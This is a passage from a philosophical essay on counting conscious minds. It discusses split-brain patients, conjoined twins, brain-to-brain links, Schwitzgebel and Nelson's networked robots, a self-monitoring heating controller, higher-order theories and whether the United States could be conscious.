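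Bekir and colleagues suggest that the remnant may need to be a minimum size to prevent disconnection, because an earlier patient, JKN, may have had a smaller piece of splenium and showed some disconnection. But JKN was probably tested within a year of surgery, and other patients with only the splenium left also had partial disconnections when researchers tested them within six months. BT's brain may have needed years to develop new routes, and the team has no earlier tests of him for comparison. Miller reports signs of "unusual routing", in which signals from the front of one hemisphere may travel to the back before they cross.

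### How many streams?

The same behaviour is compatible with several accounts of what a patient with a complete cut experiences.

#### Two streams

Sperry thought each hemisphere had its own experiences after the operation, and Tononi explained this with a simple model of IIT. Cutting the connections between two halves of a network replaces one highly integrated system with two smaller ones. There is also a third system, which contains both halves and a shared input from beneath the cortex, but it integrates very little. Under IIT's later exclusion rule, only the two halves would have experiences. In a talk to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Koch argued that patients with partial and complete cuts support the theory. De Haan and colleagues think global workspace theory also implies two streams, since each hemisphere has its own prefrontal areas that can broadcast information.

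One objection to the idea that a split-brain patient has two thinkers is that neither hemisphere seems to notice the other. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, who believes there are two, replies in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* on The Brains Blog. She calls them L and R, after their hemispheres. Normally, we tell ourselves apart from other people because each of us feels and moves only one body. L and R share a body, so when R moves the left hand, L experiences a movement of its own body. L may say "I didn't mean to do that", but a person struggling with an addiction might say the same without suspecting that anyone else was involved.

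Schechter also holds that L and R together make up one person. A person must be able to think of themselves as the object of someone else's thoughts, and L and R can't do this with each other. R can't feel embarrassed in front of L, for example. On her view, then, the number of people need not equal the number of streams of experience.

#### One stream with divided contents

On Pinto's view, a patient has one set of experiences that the brain has failed to combine properly. De Haan and colleagues compare this to a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. They say recurrent processing theory allows for this view because the theory doesn't require integration for a unified mind. As support, they cite experiments in which healthy people follow moving objects on both sides of a screen. Each hemisphere independently tracks the objects on one side, yet the person sees them all.

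Those experiments show that one mind can contain a good deal of separate processing. But the volunteers' hemispheres were still connected, and that connection may let them see all the objects together, so the experiments don't show that it is unnecessary.

#### A stream that switches sides

The philosopher Tim Bayne has defended a third possibility, that consciousness moves back and forth between the hemispheres. On his view, there is only one stream at any moment, and the inactive side processes information unconsciously. Experiments with composite faces fit this fairly well. When the left half of one face and the right half of another appear together, patients tend to respond to only one of them. They usually go by the right half when naming the face and the left half when matching it to a picture.

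The hemispheres sometimes work at the same time, which is a difficulty for Bayne's view. In visual search, each seems to look for a target on its own side while the other is still searching. Bayne can say that one of the searches is unconscious, as much of a healthy person's visual processing is. Someone who believes in two streams will reply that we have no independent reason to think either search is unconscious.

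#### Testing the alternatives

De Haan and colleagues propose an experiment that avoids the problem of shared muscles. A patient chooses freely among four options by imagining a different activity for each, and a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents would agree about a quarter of the time. If the hemispheres agreed only that often over many trials, it would be hard to maintain that one subject was choosing.

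Agreement would be less informative, because shared signals from the brainstem could bias both hemispheres towards the same option. The test also assumes that imagining an activity on purpose requires consciousness. This is plausible, but a defender of the switching view might deny it for one hemisphere.

The results may not favour any whole number of points of view. De Haan and colleagues mention the suggestion, going back to Thomas Nagel, that a patient might have something like one and a half. Another option is partial unity, where two subjects share some experiences but not others. For instance, both might share a single feeling of alarm while each sees only its own half of the room.

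### Adding links

If cutting connections can divide a stream, adding connections might join two. Gilmore (2003), in *The Introspectibility Thesis*, imagines a device, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that lets someone connect and disconnect their hemispheres at will. He uses it to attack the view that two experiences belong together whenever it is possible to notice both in a single act of introspection. Suppose the hemispheres are disconnected while one hears a bell and the other sees a light. The person could have noticed both together by leaving the hemispheres connected, but nobody actually experiences them together, so the possibility of noticing both is not enough to make them belong together. Pinto would presumably question whether disconnecting the hemispheres divides the person's consciousness at all.

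#### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, who were born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. Brain scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the structures that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Signals could plausibly cross this bridge from one brain to the other, but a scan of its structure can't show what either twin feels.

Much of the best-known evidence about their experiences comes from their family. The journalist Susan Dominus reported some of it in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011. Relatives said that one twin could tell what the other was looking at, and that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, tried to scrape it off her tongue when only Krista was eating it.

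These stories deserve attention because the family has watched the twins for thousands of hours. But the stories are not controlled tests, and the twins have even more opportunities for cross-cueing than two hemispheres do, because they can hear each other and feel each other move. An experimenter could cover one twin's eyes and ears, prevent her sister from signalling to her, put a randomly chosen flavour on the sister's tongue, and ask the first twin to identify it. If she succeeded, information about taste would have crossed between the brains.

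Success would still leave open whether there are two similar tastes, one in each twin's stream, or a single taste that belongs to both. Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, calls the second possibility experience-sharing and argues that it is coherent, against the common view that an experience can have only one owner. One twin enjoyed the ketchup and the other didn't, which suggests two subjects, but they could react differently to a taste they shared.

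#### BrainNet

Researchers have also connected healthy brains with machines. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, linked people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two Senders could see a falling block and the gap beneath it, while a Receiver, who couldn't see the gap, had to decide whether to rotate the block. A trial went as follows:

1. Each Sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second for "rotate" or 15 times a second for "do not rotate".
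2. Electrodes on the Sender's scalp detected which frequency was stronger in the brain's activity, and a computer passed on the answer.
3. A magnetic pulse to the back of the Receiver's head produced a brief flash of light for "rotate" and no flash for "do not rotate". The Receiver got one answer from each Sender.
4. The Receiver chose by looking at one of two flashing lights.
5. The Senders saw the result halfway through the block's fall and sent a second round of advice.

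Five groups played 16 trials each and got an average of 13 right (81.25 per cent). The software made one Sender unreliable by reversing the correct answer in 10 of the 16 trials, and the Receivers gradually learned to follow the other Sender.

Each Sender transmitted at most one bit per round. Because of errors and disagreements, the Receiver's decisions carried only 0.336 bits of information about a good Sender's decisions and 0.051 bits about a bad Sender's. Over the 32 rounds of a session, the total for the good Sender is about 11 bits. These figures may be slightly too high because small samples inflate the measure. Jiang and colleagues estimate the inflation at 0.045 bits and call it negligible, but it is nearly as large as the bad Sender's figure.

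Nobody takes BrainNet to merge three minds. The way the signal arrives seems to matter more than its low rate. Pinto's estimate of the rate in split-brain patients is not far above BrainNet's, and he thinks each patient has one mind. A conversation would carry more bits than either. In BrainNet, the Receiver saw a flash and had to remember what it meant, as someone might when reading a signal lamp, and nothing in the Sender's view of the game became directly available to the Receiver's memory or planning. The hemispheres of a split-brain patient also share a brainstem, a body and a past.

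Larger networks of brains are still mostly theoretical. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes plans to exchange thoughts and emotions over much faster wireless connections. If a faster link still delivered flashes for someone to interpret, it would be like a better telegraph, and there is no obvious reason why it should become a stream of conscious experience.

### Two hundred robots and a computer

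Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe an "ancillary mind", a system in which both the speed and the kind of connection can vary. They take the idea from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. In their example, a computer named Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface, in ten platoons of 20. They assume that machines can be conscious and that what matters is how a system processes information.

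The minds are fairly easy to count in the extreme cases. If the robots only relay pictures and sounds to Aleph, there is one mind with many eyes and ears. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes messages, there are 200 minds. If Aleph and the robots all think, the count depends on the signals between them. When the signals carry so little information that each must interpret a message before the message can affect its beliefs or actions, there are 201 minds communicating. When the signals are fast and carry enough information to reach each other's centres of thought and movement directly, it hardly matters where any particular step takes place, and there is one mind in 201 places.

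Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in what lies between thin and thick. In their example, Platoon A looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen robots judge that half are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph could combine these judgements in various ways:

- It could adopt the majority's answer of 50 per cent.
- It could average them in proportion to the number of robots, which gives 0.5 × 16/20 + 0.7 × 4/20 = 54 per cent.
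- It could keep both, with 80 per cent confidence in the majority's answer and 20 per cent in the minority's.

Suppose it settles on 50 per cent and sends this estimate back. For the other nine platoons, which have never seen the field, this is new information. The four dissenting robots might give up their own estimate, or compromise at 60 per cent. Decisions can be combined in the same way. If robot A1's plan to pick Flower 1 has a strength of 3.4 and Aleph's plan for it to pick Flower 2 has a strength of 2.6, A1 picks Flower 1. It would also pick Flower 1 if the stronger plan were Aleph's and the weaker plan its own.

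When Aleph checks what a robot currently believes about the flowers, it is asking someone else if the signals between them are thin, and introspecting if they are thick. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that for signals in between, there may be no fact about whether Aleph is asking or introspecting.

They support this by imagining engineers who start with 201 separate minds and add connections one bit at a time until there is a single mind. It would be surprising if one bit changed the number from 201 to 1. If no bit does, some systems in the middle have no definite number of minds. Such a system would definitely contain at least one mind, so this is different from the uncertainty about whether a very simple creature has a mind. The intermediate numbers are no easier to assign, since someone could also count one mind per platoon, or 202 minds if the whole system had a mind as well as its parts.

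#### Sudden changes

One objection is that gradually adding connections between the robots might have a sudden effect, as gradual cooling does when water freezes. The robots might behave like separate individuals up to some level of connection and then abruptly start to work as one.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that this could happen, but they see no reason to expect it in every possible design, or to expect the change to fall exactly at the boundary between one mind and many. Even sudden changes in nature usually pass through a brief intermediate stage.

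If the threshold that Bekir and colleagues propose exists, it would be some evidence for the objection in human brains. BT seems entirely unified with only a tenth of his corpus callosum intact, so the effects of cutting it are clearly not proportional to the amount cut. But the earlier patients with only a splenium could transfer some kinds of information and not others, so they look more like intermediate cases than like people on one side of a sharp threshold.

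#### A definite number of subjects

Another objection is that experience does not vary by degrees, even though the connections do. On this view, which Schwitzgebel and Nelson call discrete phenomenal realism, either there is something it is like to be robot A1 or there isn't, so the number of subjects must always be a whole number.

Their main reply is that the view separates experience from everything else about the mind. One extra bit of connection would turn 201 streams into one, yet the robots would behave and describe themselves almost exactly as before, and none would report having merged with the others.

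They also describe a case of overlap, in which robots A1 and A2 do most of their thinking in a shared box that hovers between them, and a little in their own bodies. The box produces experiences that seem to belong to both robots, and each body adds one experience of its own. A discrete realist could say that the two minds share the experiences in the box, or that the box produces a separate copy of them for each mind.

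Both answers face a problem if the robots' unique experiences can be switched off. Each of 200 robots might have 999,999 experiences from the box and one unique experience, such as a barely noticeable circle at the edge of vision. If the 200 minds become one when someone switches the unique experiences off, a tiny change in experience has removed 199 subjects, and flicking the switch repeatedly would keep creating and destroying them. If 200 minds remain, they have exactly the same experiences from the same machinery, and it is hard to say what makes them 200.

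Someone might be willing to accept these consequences. IIT's proponents already accept that a one-way machine could match a person's behaviour without having any experience, so an unreported change in the number of subjects should not trouble them much more. Their theory also gives a reason to expect sharp changes, because adding a link can raise a whole system's score just above those of its parts. The argument is more persuasive for functionalists, who can't easily explain why the number of minds should jump when the system works almost as it did before.

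The robots could harvest the same field in either arrangement, which is a difficulty for Schwitzgebel's condition about goals. Two hundred individuals with good radios and a sensible plan can coordinate very well, as can the two hemispheres of a split-brain patient making breakfast. A shared goal and successful cooperation may be necessary for a single stream, but we would also expect them from a competent team.

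## A tiny controller that monitors itself

Unlike a download, which moves an enormous number of bits without goals or self-monitoring, a small heating controller can have both while handling very few bits. If the controller has no experience, then goals and self-monitoring in this minimal sense are not sufficient for experience. Schwitzgebel could agree, since he suggests only that they are necessary, but that leaves open what else a system needs, or how much more goal-directedness and self-monitoring.

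### Building the controller

The simplest version reads a room thermometer once a minute and measures nothing about itself. It switches a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and makes no change in between. It sends the heater at most one bit per minute. The controller already meets the condition about goals, read literally, because it adjusts its behaviour to its circumstances and so keeps the room near 20 degrees. But the adjustment is barely flexible, and with a single heater there is nothing to coordinate.

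A second version can also open a vent or lower a blind. It uses a simple model of the room to calculate the temperature each action would produce. Suppose the room is at 24 degrees on a cool day. The model predicts 21 degrees for opening the vent, 23 for lowering the blind and 24 for doing nothing, so the controller opens the vent. On a hot day the vent would let in warmer air, so the controller lowers the blind instead. This behaviour is modestly flexible and coordinated. It also meets the stricter condition from the discussion of dreams, that a system represent the results of possible actions and use those representations to choose between the actions.

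A third version estimates how far its own thermometer is off. Before each reading, it predicts a temperature m, and the variance P measures how uncertain that prediction is. The reading z has an error variance R. The controller combines them like this:

new estimate = m + K(z − m), where K = P / (P + R).

The controller isn't given R, so it has to estimate it. If the errors in its predictions and thermometer readings are independent, the squared difference between reading and prediction should average P + R. The controller therefore keeps a running average of the squared differences and subtracts P.

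Suppose the prediction is 20 degrees, P is 1 and the thermometer reads 26 degrees. If R is also 1, K is ½ and the new estimate is 23 degrees, so the controller switches the heater off. If instead the squared differences have recently averaged 25, R is about 24 and K is 0.04. The new estimate is then 20.24 degrees, so the controller leaves the heater on.

| Version | Goal-directed responsiveness | Self-monitoring |
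|---|---|---|
| Set point | Yes, with one device | No |
| Several actions | Yes, and it compares predicted results | Hardly any |
| Estimates its sensor's error | Yes, and it compares predicted results | Yes, of one quantity |

The third version tracks one of its own states and uses the result to guide its actions, so it meets the definition of self-monitoring used here. Its estimate of that state can also be wrong. An open window, for example, makes its predictions fail, which raises its estimate of the thermometer's error even though the thermometer is fine.

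The controller needs perhaps a dozen stored numbers. If each is 20 bits long and is rewritten every minute, that comes to 4 bits per second, compared with 10^17 for the download. Being "sophisticated" is the only one of Schwitzgebel's requirements that the controller clearly fails, and the same is true of error-checking in a file transfer.

### Is it an agent?

One might object that 20 degrees is the designer's goal and not the controller's. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, offer a test that doesn't depend on who set the goal. They ask how a system turns its input I into its output R, allowing for some random error ε:

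- **Class I:** R = αI + ε. The system scales its input and keeps no memory. The factor α may drift, but not because of the input.
- **Class II:** R = T[I] + ε. The system transforms its input by a rule T that can draw on memory but never changes.
- **Class III:** the rule itself changes in response to the system's own earlier outputs, so that T at the next step = G(T, R).

They argue that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent.

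Their treatment of thermostats is confusing. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though engineers often use both names for the same device. An observer should be able to work out a Class I system's input from its output, but from an on/off signal the observer can tell only which side of a threshold the temperature is on. In their thermostat simulation, the switch follows a fixed schedule regardless of the input, so it doesn't regulate anything. By the definitions, the first controller seems to belong in Class II. The third plausibly reaches Class III, because its past estimates affect how much weight it gives to later readings.

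Kagan and colleagues' own example of Class III is smaller still. They simulate a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages and currents it has already experienced, and add a few slow averages of its internal state. One of these adjusts an offset b added to the device's input:

db/dt = γ(η* − η̄),

where η̄ is the average internal state, η* is a target for it and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The device thus tracks its own state, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. Kagan and colleagues regard adaptivity of this sort as a minimal expression of agency, but they distinguish it from conscious agency. Their test can therefore exclude some systems, but it can't show that any of the remaining ones has experiences.

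### The small network argument

The controller is a variation on an argument that Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) made against several theories of consciousness in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. They claimed that for each theory, a very small network has the features that supposedly produce consciousness, yet nobody would want to call it conscious.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A network that has it |
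|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Synchronised activity | Three interconnected neurons that fire together |
| A loop of perception and action | Two neurons, one that senses temperature and one that switches a heater |
| Competition that settles into a stable, resonant state | Seven neurons: three inputs, three competitors and one that controls vigilance |
| Complexity, on an early measure by Tononi and Edelman | Nine neurons in three weakly connected groups |

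Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) extend the argument to global workspace theory in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*. Two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would satisfy the theory.

If one of these networks has the feature but no experience, the feature is not sufficient for consciousness. Aaronson's argument about the lattice has the same form, and both arguments rely on a judgement that nobody can check. The judgement may be easier to agree with here, because two neurons have almost none of the complicated structure of a huge lattice.

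The nine-neuron example is less convincing than the others. Herzog and colleagues give each group a large range of states by imagining that its three neurons set a series of bits by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, and each later vote half as long as the one before, so the total stays below 200 milliseconds however many bits there are. But the tenth vote takes only about 0.2 milliseconds, which is shorter than a typical nerve impulse. The example works mathematically, but three real neurons could not have an unlimited range of states.

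*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) discusses a related objection. Researchers have mainly used global workspace theory to distinguish conscious from unconscious information within people, and entering the workspace might make information conscious only in a brain that already has whatever else experience requires. A workspace theorist who accepts this no longer has to call a tiny network conscious, but then can't use the theory to tell which other systems are conscious.

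### Three possible replies

#### Accepting minimal consciousness

Someone could accept that the small networks are conscious in a very simple way. IIT's proponents say this about a photodiode with a one-bit memory. The theory in *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) also attributes simple consciousness to small networks, but only if they predict their inputs, bind information together, estimate future value and learn actions. They must also have sensors, actuators and rewards. The heating controller doesn't learn new actions, so it would not qualify, but a slightly larger one might.

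This theory supports Schwitzgebel's condition about goals more directly than the four theories introduced at the start, because it makes valuing and acting part of what consciousness is. But it would be hard to reconcile with dreams if the sensors and actuators had to be in use during an experience.

Accepting minimal consciousness avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but Doerig and colleagues argue that the choice of criterion is still arbitrary. In people, researchers can compare what happens when someone sees a picture with what happens when a mask hides it. They can't make this comparison in a pair of neurons, so no evidence favours one criterion over another. That conclusion seems too strong if a theory has done well in tests on people and also explains why its mechanism produces experience, but no theory has yet done both.

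If a system of fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain might contain billions of conscious subsystems. The theory would then need something like IIT's exclusion rule to explain why a person seems to have only one stream of consciousness.

#### Requiring a threshold

The number of neurons is a poor threshold for consciousness, which weakens another reply, that the networks are too small. Herzog and colleagues imagine a line of 10^10 neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, and see no obvious reason why it would be a better candidate for consciousness than a line of three. Doerig and colleagues add that millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like a single neuron.

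A complexity threshold is more promising, but it needs a justification. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that requiring a minimum size or complexity is unscientific if the requirement explains nothing further and serves only to avoid an uncomfortable result. It also asks what distinguishes a small global workspace from a large one if broadcasting produces experience.

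The threshold would not have to be exact. One grain of sand isn't a heap, even though nobody can say how many grains make one. But there would have to be a reason to think that complexity makes a difference. The perturbational complexity index provides such a reason for human brains, though applying its threshold, or any equivalent, to a controller would be a guess.

Workspace theory suggests its own threshold, since ignition happens only when feedback amplifies a signal enough to spread. This threshold follows from the theory and wasn't added to exclude small systems. It doesn't exclude them, because two neurons can also amplify each other's signals.

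#### Adding a condition

The remaining reply is to add a requirement that the small network doesn't meet. Herzog and colleagues consider attention, but one extra input from another small group of neurons can provide a simple form of it. They also consider cognition, and point out that a basic calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2. Goals and self-monitoring are other possible requirements, but the controller already has both.

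Doerig and colleagues raise a different worry about this reply. If the added ingredient is what excludes the small networks, it may matter more to consciousness than the theory's original mechanism.

Almost any functional theory will face this problem because, as *A Case for AI Consciousness* explains, simplicity is a virtue in a theory, and a simple system can satisfy a simple functional description. The small network argument is therefore not a fair reason to prefer one functional theory over another. But defenders of each theory would still need to explain why more of the function they favour should bring experience into existence, or else accept that a little of it already does.

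### Higher-order theories

Higher-order theories are more specific about which kind of self-monitoring matters. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, a thought that you are in a mental state makes that state conscious. The thought must not seem to come from evidence. If a friend persuades you that you must be angry because you keep slamming doors, that doesn't make your anger conscious. The higher-order thought doesn't have to be conscious itself. If it did, it would need a further thought about it, and so on forever.

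The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposes a more basic requirement, which a person can meet without having a concept of seeing. Sensory activity in the brain can come from perceiving, imagining or remembering something, or it can be noise. Lau thinks an automatic mechanism, probably in the prefrontal cortex, sorts these cases, and that a perception is conscious when the mechanism classifies the activity as a reliable reflection of the world at that moment.

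The third controller does something similar when it estimates whether an odd reading reflects the room or a faulty thermometer. Lau could deny that a temperature reading is a perceptual state, but he would have to explain what it lacks without appealing to experience. Doerig and colleagues see this as part of a general dilemma. If a higher-order representation is just a second stage of computation, any two-stage program is conscious. If it is a thought in the ordinary human sense, the theory needs a criterion for what would count as one in another animal or a machine.

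#### Blindsight and the prefrontal cortex

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight: they say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess the location or movement of objects there far better than chance. Signals still travel from the eye to other structures, such as the superior colliculus in the midbrain, and can guide a response. Kagan and colleagues suggest that blindsight may be an example of Class II processing in people, where a fixed rule produces a fairly complex response without awareness.

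Higher-order theorists can say that these patients have visual states but don't represent themselves as seeing. But the evidence also fits other theories. The damage removes most of the feedback that recurrent processing theory requires, and leaves much less information for the broadcast that global workspace theory requires. Some critics, including the philosopher Ian Phillips, argue that the patients have faint experiences but hesitate to describe them as seeing.

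Lau and Richard Passingham tried to avoid these problems in 2006 by testing healthy volunteers, who identified shapes that a mask partly hid. The volunteers were equally accurate at two different delays between shape and mask, but they said they had seen the shape more often at one delay than at the other. Part of the prefrontal cortex was more active at the delay with more reports of seeing the shape. Because accuracy was the same, better processing of the shape alone is unlikely to explain the extra activity. The activity could still reflect the volunteers' confidence or their decision about what to report, rather than the experience itself.

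Attempts to disrupt this area have given mixed results. One team reported in 2010 that magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging how clearly they had seen something. Another team failed to find the effect in 2017, and the two teams disagree about how to analyse the data. People with extensive frontal damage can generally still see and describe things, which seems to count against the theory, but its defenders reply that the damage rarely removes all the relevant tissue on both sides of the brain.

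The Cogitate experiment is also less of a problem for higher-order theory than for workspace theory. Researchers couldn't detect a face's orientation from activity in the prefrontal cortex, but a higher-order representation might only need to mark a signal elsewhere in the brain as reliable, without copying its details.

#### Infants and animals

Newborn babies presumably don't have thoughts about their own mental states. If conscious experience requires such thoughts, a hungry baby feels nothing, and most animals feel nothing when they are injured. Some higher-order theorists accept the conclusion about most animals. Many people would rather reject the theory, because they are more confident that a crying baby feels something than they are in any argument for the theory.

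Lau's version largely avoids this objection because a fairly simple brain could distinguish signals from noise. But loosening the requirement for babies also makes it easier for a controller to meet. A higher-order theorist who wants to count the baby as conscious but not the controller needs to identify a kind of self-representation that only the baby has, and give a reason for thinking that experience begins there.

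#### Dennett's loops

Dennett offered a way to place trees, simple robots and people on one scale. He thought a cherry tree or a simple robot responds only to things outside it, whereas people also respond to their own states in complex, recursive loops. For example, someone might notice that they are angry, feel ashamed of it, try to calm down and then check whether they have.

The third controller has one loop of this sort. Its estimate of the thermometer's error affects its estimate of the temperature, which affects its next prediction, which affects its next estimate of the error. Dennett could reply that one loop over a single number is very different from the human case. He thought the everyday concept of consciousness has vague borders and starts to break down when we apply it to minds much simpler than ours, including those of many animals. On that view, there may be no fact about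 exactly where consciousness begins, so nobody has to defend a particular threshold. But the view makes few testable predictions about simple systems.

### How much weight theories give to self-modelling

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, try to put numbers on disagreements like these. Their model covers 13 "stances", which include scientific theories and looser outlooks, such as the idea that anything that seems like a person is probably conscious. It estimates how likely a system is to be conscious as follows:

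1. Every system starts with a probability of 1 in 6.
2. Experts judge how likely the system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as internal representations of itself.
3. The indicators raise or lower the probability that the system has broader features, such as self-modelling or agency.
4. Each stance treats some features as evidence for consciousness, with a strength that Shiller and colleagues set after reading the literature and consulting specialists.
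5. The model averages the results, either equally or according to how plausible 13 experts found each stance.

Eight of the stances give weight to self-modelling, coherence or the pursuit of goals:

| Stance | Self-modelling | Coherence | Agency or goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theory | Overwhelming | Moderate | None |
| Attention schema theory (a model of one's own attention) | Strong | Moderate | None |
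| Integrated information theory | None | Strong | None |
| Global workspace theory | None | Strong | None |
| Resemblance to a person | None | Moderate | Moderate |
| Control of a body | None | None | Strong |
| Representing things as good or bad | None | None | Moderate |
| Computational resemblance to humans | None | None | Moderate |

No stance gives weight to both self-modelling and goals, the combination Schwitzgebel suggests. This may be partly because the model treats each feature as separate evidence, so it can't easily represent a theory in which two features matter only together. Coherence is hard to interpret because Shiller and colleagues' list of features doesn't define it.

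Under higher-order theory, confirming that a system models itself multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45. Starting from odds of 1 to 5, this gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent, before considering the other features. Confirming that the system doesn't model itself divides the starting odds by about ten, which gives a probability of 2 per cent. Under global workspace theory, self-modelling makes no direct difference.

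The results for chickens illustrate the objection about animals. Their probability of consciousness is 0.82 under the stance that emphasises control of a body, but only 0.20 under higher-order theory, barely above the starting figure of 0.17. These numbers come from only two expert surveys. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking the probabilities at face value, because they depend heavily on the starting figure and nobody can check them against known cases. They have more confidence in how the model ranks different systems.

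The model hasn't been applied to a heating controller, and applying it could not settle whether one is conscious. The model counts a feature as present only if the system has it "to a sufficient degree", so the experts' answers depend on how much they think is sufficient. Under higher-order theory, that judgement alone could move the controller's probability of being conscious from 2 per cent to 90 per cent.

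## The United States as a possible conscious being

The heating controller has a goal and monitors itself, but it handles only a few bits per second. According to Schwitzgebel, the United States has far more sophisticated goals and self-monitoring, and its people exchange information on roughly the scale of a brain. He therefore uses the country as an example of a system with everything the download lacks. He claims that if materialism is true, the United States probably has its own stream of experience, in addition to those of its people.

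Schwitzgebel uses "the United States" to mean a concrete thing, spread out in space, that has people among its parts. In reply to Kammerer, he suggests that a reasonable boundary would include citizens, residents and their artefacts, especially their computers, but exclude the land and unharvested crops. Messages between computers would then count as activity inside the country, and farming and mining as its actions on its surroundings.

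### Squids, ants and rabbits

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If materialism is true, people have experiences because their matter has the right organisation.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would have experiences too, even if their bodies were very different from ours.
3. Some of these aliens could have gaps between their parts, or have smaller animals as parts, so neither feature rules out experience.
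4. Rabbits have experiences, so experience doesn't require language or human intelligence.
5. A scattered group with only modest intelligence could therefore have experiences, if it had the right organisation.
6. The United States has all the kinds of organisation that materialists usually treat as signs of consciousness.
7. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the claims about aliens with two invented species. One is the Sirian supersquid, which is as intelligent, talkative and artistic as a person, but whose brain is spread through a thousand tentacles that signal to one another with light. The tentacles can detach and hunt far apart, and because light is fast, this hardly disturbs the animal's thinking. Supersquids report a single stream of experience. It would be odd to say that a supersquid is conscious while its tentacles are attached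 but loses consciousness when they detach. Schwitzgebel calls the prejudice against scattered beings "contiguism".

Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and think at about a tenth of our speed, but they learn our language, attend our schools and win elections. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Antheads love Shakespeare, though none of the insects inside them knows who he was. This case is closer to a country because the parts are animals with their own sense organs and nervous systems.

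Schwitzgebel adds "squidbits", which have detachable limbs but are only about as intelligent as rabbits. If we think rabbits are conscious because their behaviour is moderately complex, the same reason applies to squidbits, whose behaviour is equally complex. If we think so because rabbits have bodies like ours, a supersquid could argue that squidbits are conscious because they have bodies like its own.

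However, the support for the conclusion weakens as the argument proceeds. A supersquid can describe its experiences, and a rabbit, though it can't, has a brain much like ours. A squidbit can't describe its experiences and doesn't have a brain like ours, but it closely resembles a creature that can describe its experiences. No such creature resembles the United States that closely. Antheads come nearest, but their insects can respond to the effects of individual nerve impulses in their neighbours, and people don't affect one another in nearly that much detail. The alien cases may lead a materialist to accept that some scattered group could be conscious, but the claim that the United States is conscious depends almost entirely on step 6.

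A materialist could reject the argument at an earlier step by denying that rabbits have experiences. The most common view of this kind is that experience requires language. Schwitzgebel considers that view at least as strange as his own conclusion, because it implies that dogs and human infants feel nothing. The language requirement might not even exclude the United States, since the country issues threats and official statements.

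One could also object that the United States is not an organism. Schwitzgebel replies that a conscious android wouldn't be one either, and that the country has many features of organisms. Its people are like cells, which farmers and lorry drivers feed, doctors repair and soldiers defend. The country also formed by splitting off from Great Britain, and it nearly split again in the 1860s. The comparison with reproduction is loose, but that matters little to the argument, because nobody has explained why a brain would need to belong to something that reproduces in order to have experiences.

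### Counting the connections

Schwitzgebel makes three estimates to show that the country exchanges enough information:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in a human brain | 10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each | 10^14 |
| Light-sensitive cells responding to other people's actions | 3 × 10^8 people × 10^8 cells × 1/300 | 10^14 |
| Internet video | 3 × 10^8 people × 1/300 × 10^6 bits per second | 10^12 bits per second |

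The arithmetic is correct, but the fraction in the second row is an assumption, not a measurement. Schwitzgebel proposes to count at least one three-hundredth of what Americans' eyes receive as information from other people, because most Americans spend most of their time in surroundings that people have made. One three-hundredth is also exactly the fraction needed to match the brain.

The estimates may not measure the same thing. A painted wall stimulates millions of cells in the eye, but they all carry nearly the same small amount of information about the painter. The eye also compresses its signals before sending them to the brain, since each optic nerve has only about a million fibres. Counting fibres instead of cells reduces the figure to 10^12. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that attention filters out most of what people see, but replies that the same is true of signals between neurons.

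The video figure is a poor example for a different reason. A million people streaming video are a million downloads, so the traffic runs almost entirely one way, and if everyone watches the same programme, nearly all of it is copies. In the same chapter of his book, he also says that a download of 10^14 bits per second would not be enough, and the video total is only a hundredth of that.

Conversation carries much less information than video. At 150 words a minute and a generous ten bits per word, a listener receives 25 bits per second. If all 300 million people were listening to someone at once, the total would be 7.5 × 10^9 bits per second, less than a hundredth of the video figure.

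Still, the country doesn't need to match a human brain to be conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that mice, if they are conscious, have fewer than 10^8 neurons. At a thousand connections each, that is fewer than 10^11 connections, so the country would still match a mouse if his estimate for the eyes were a thousand times too high. Quantity probably doesn't rule out consciousness in the United States. But no major theory makes experience depend on quantity alone, so these numbers give us little reason to think the country is conscious.

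### The whole country or its agencies?

Schwitzgebel gives a list of things the United States has done in pursuit of goals. He asks whether they show less information, coordination or intelligence than a hamster has. Some of his examples involve many more parts of the country than others:

| Example | Who responds | How much of the country takes part |
|---|---|---|
| The army goes round a mountain instead of crashing into it | Drivers and their commanders | Very little |
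| The CIA finds Osama bin Laden and the country kills him | Intelligence agencies, special forces and the White House | Very little |
| Astronomers watch for dangerous asteroids | A few observatories and offices | Very little, unless they find one |
| The population spreads west and develops mines and farms | Settlers, companies, soldiers and government | A great deal |
| The country reacts to the attacks of September 2001 | Many levels of government and much of the public | A great deal |

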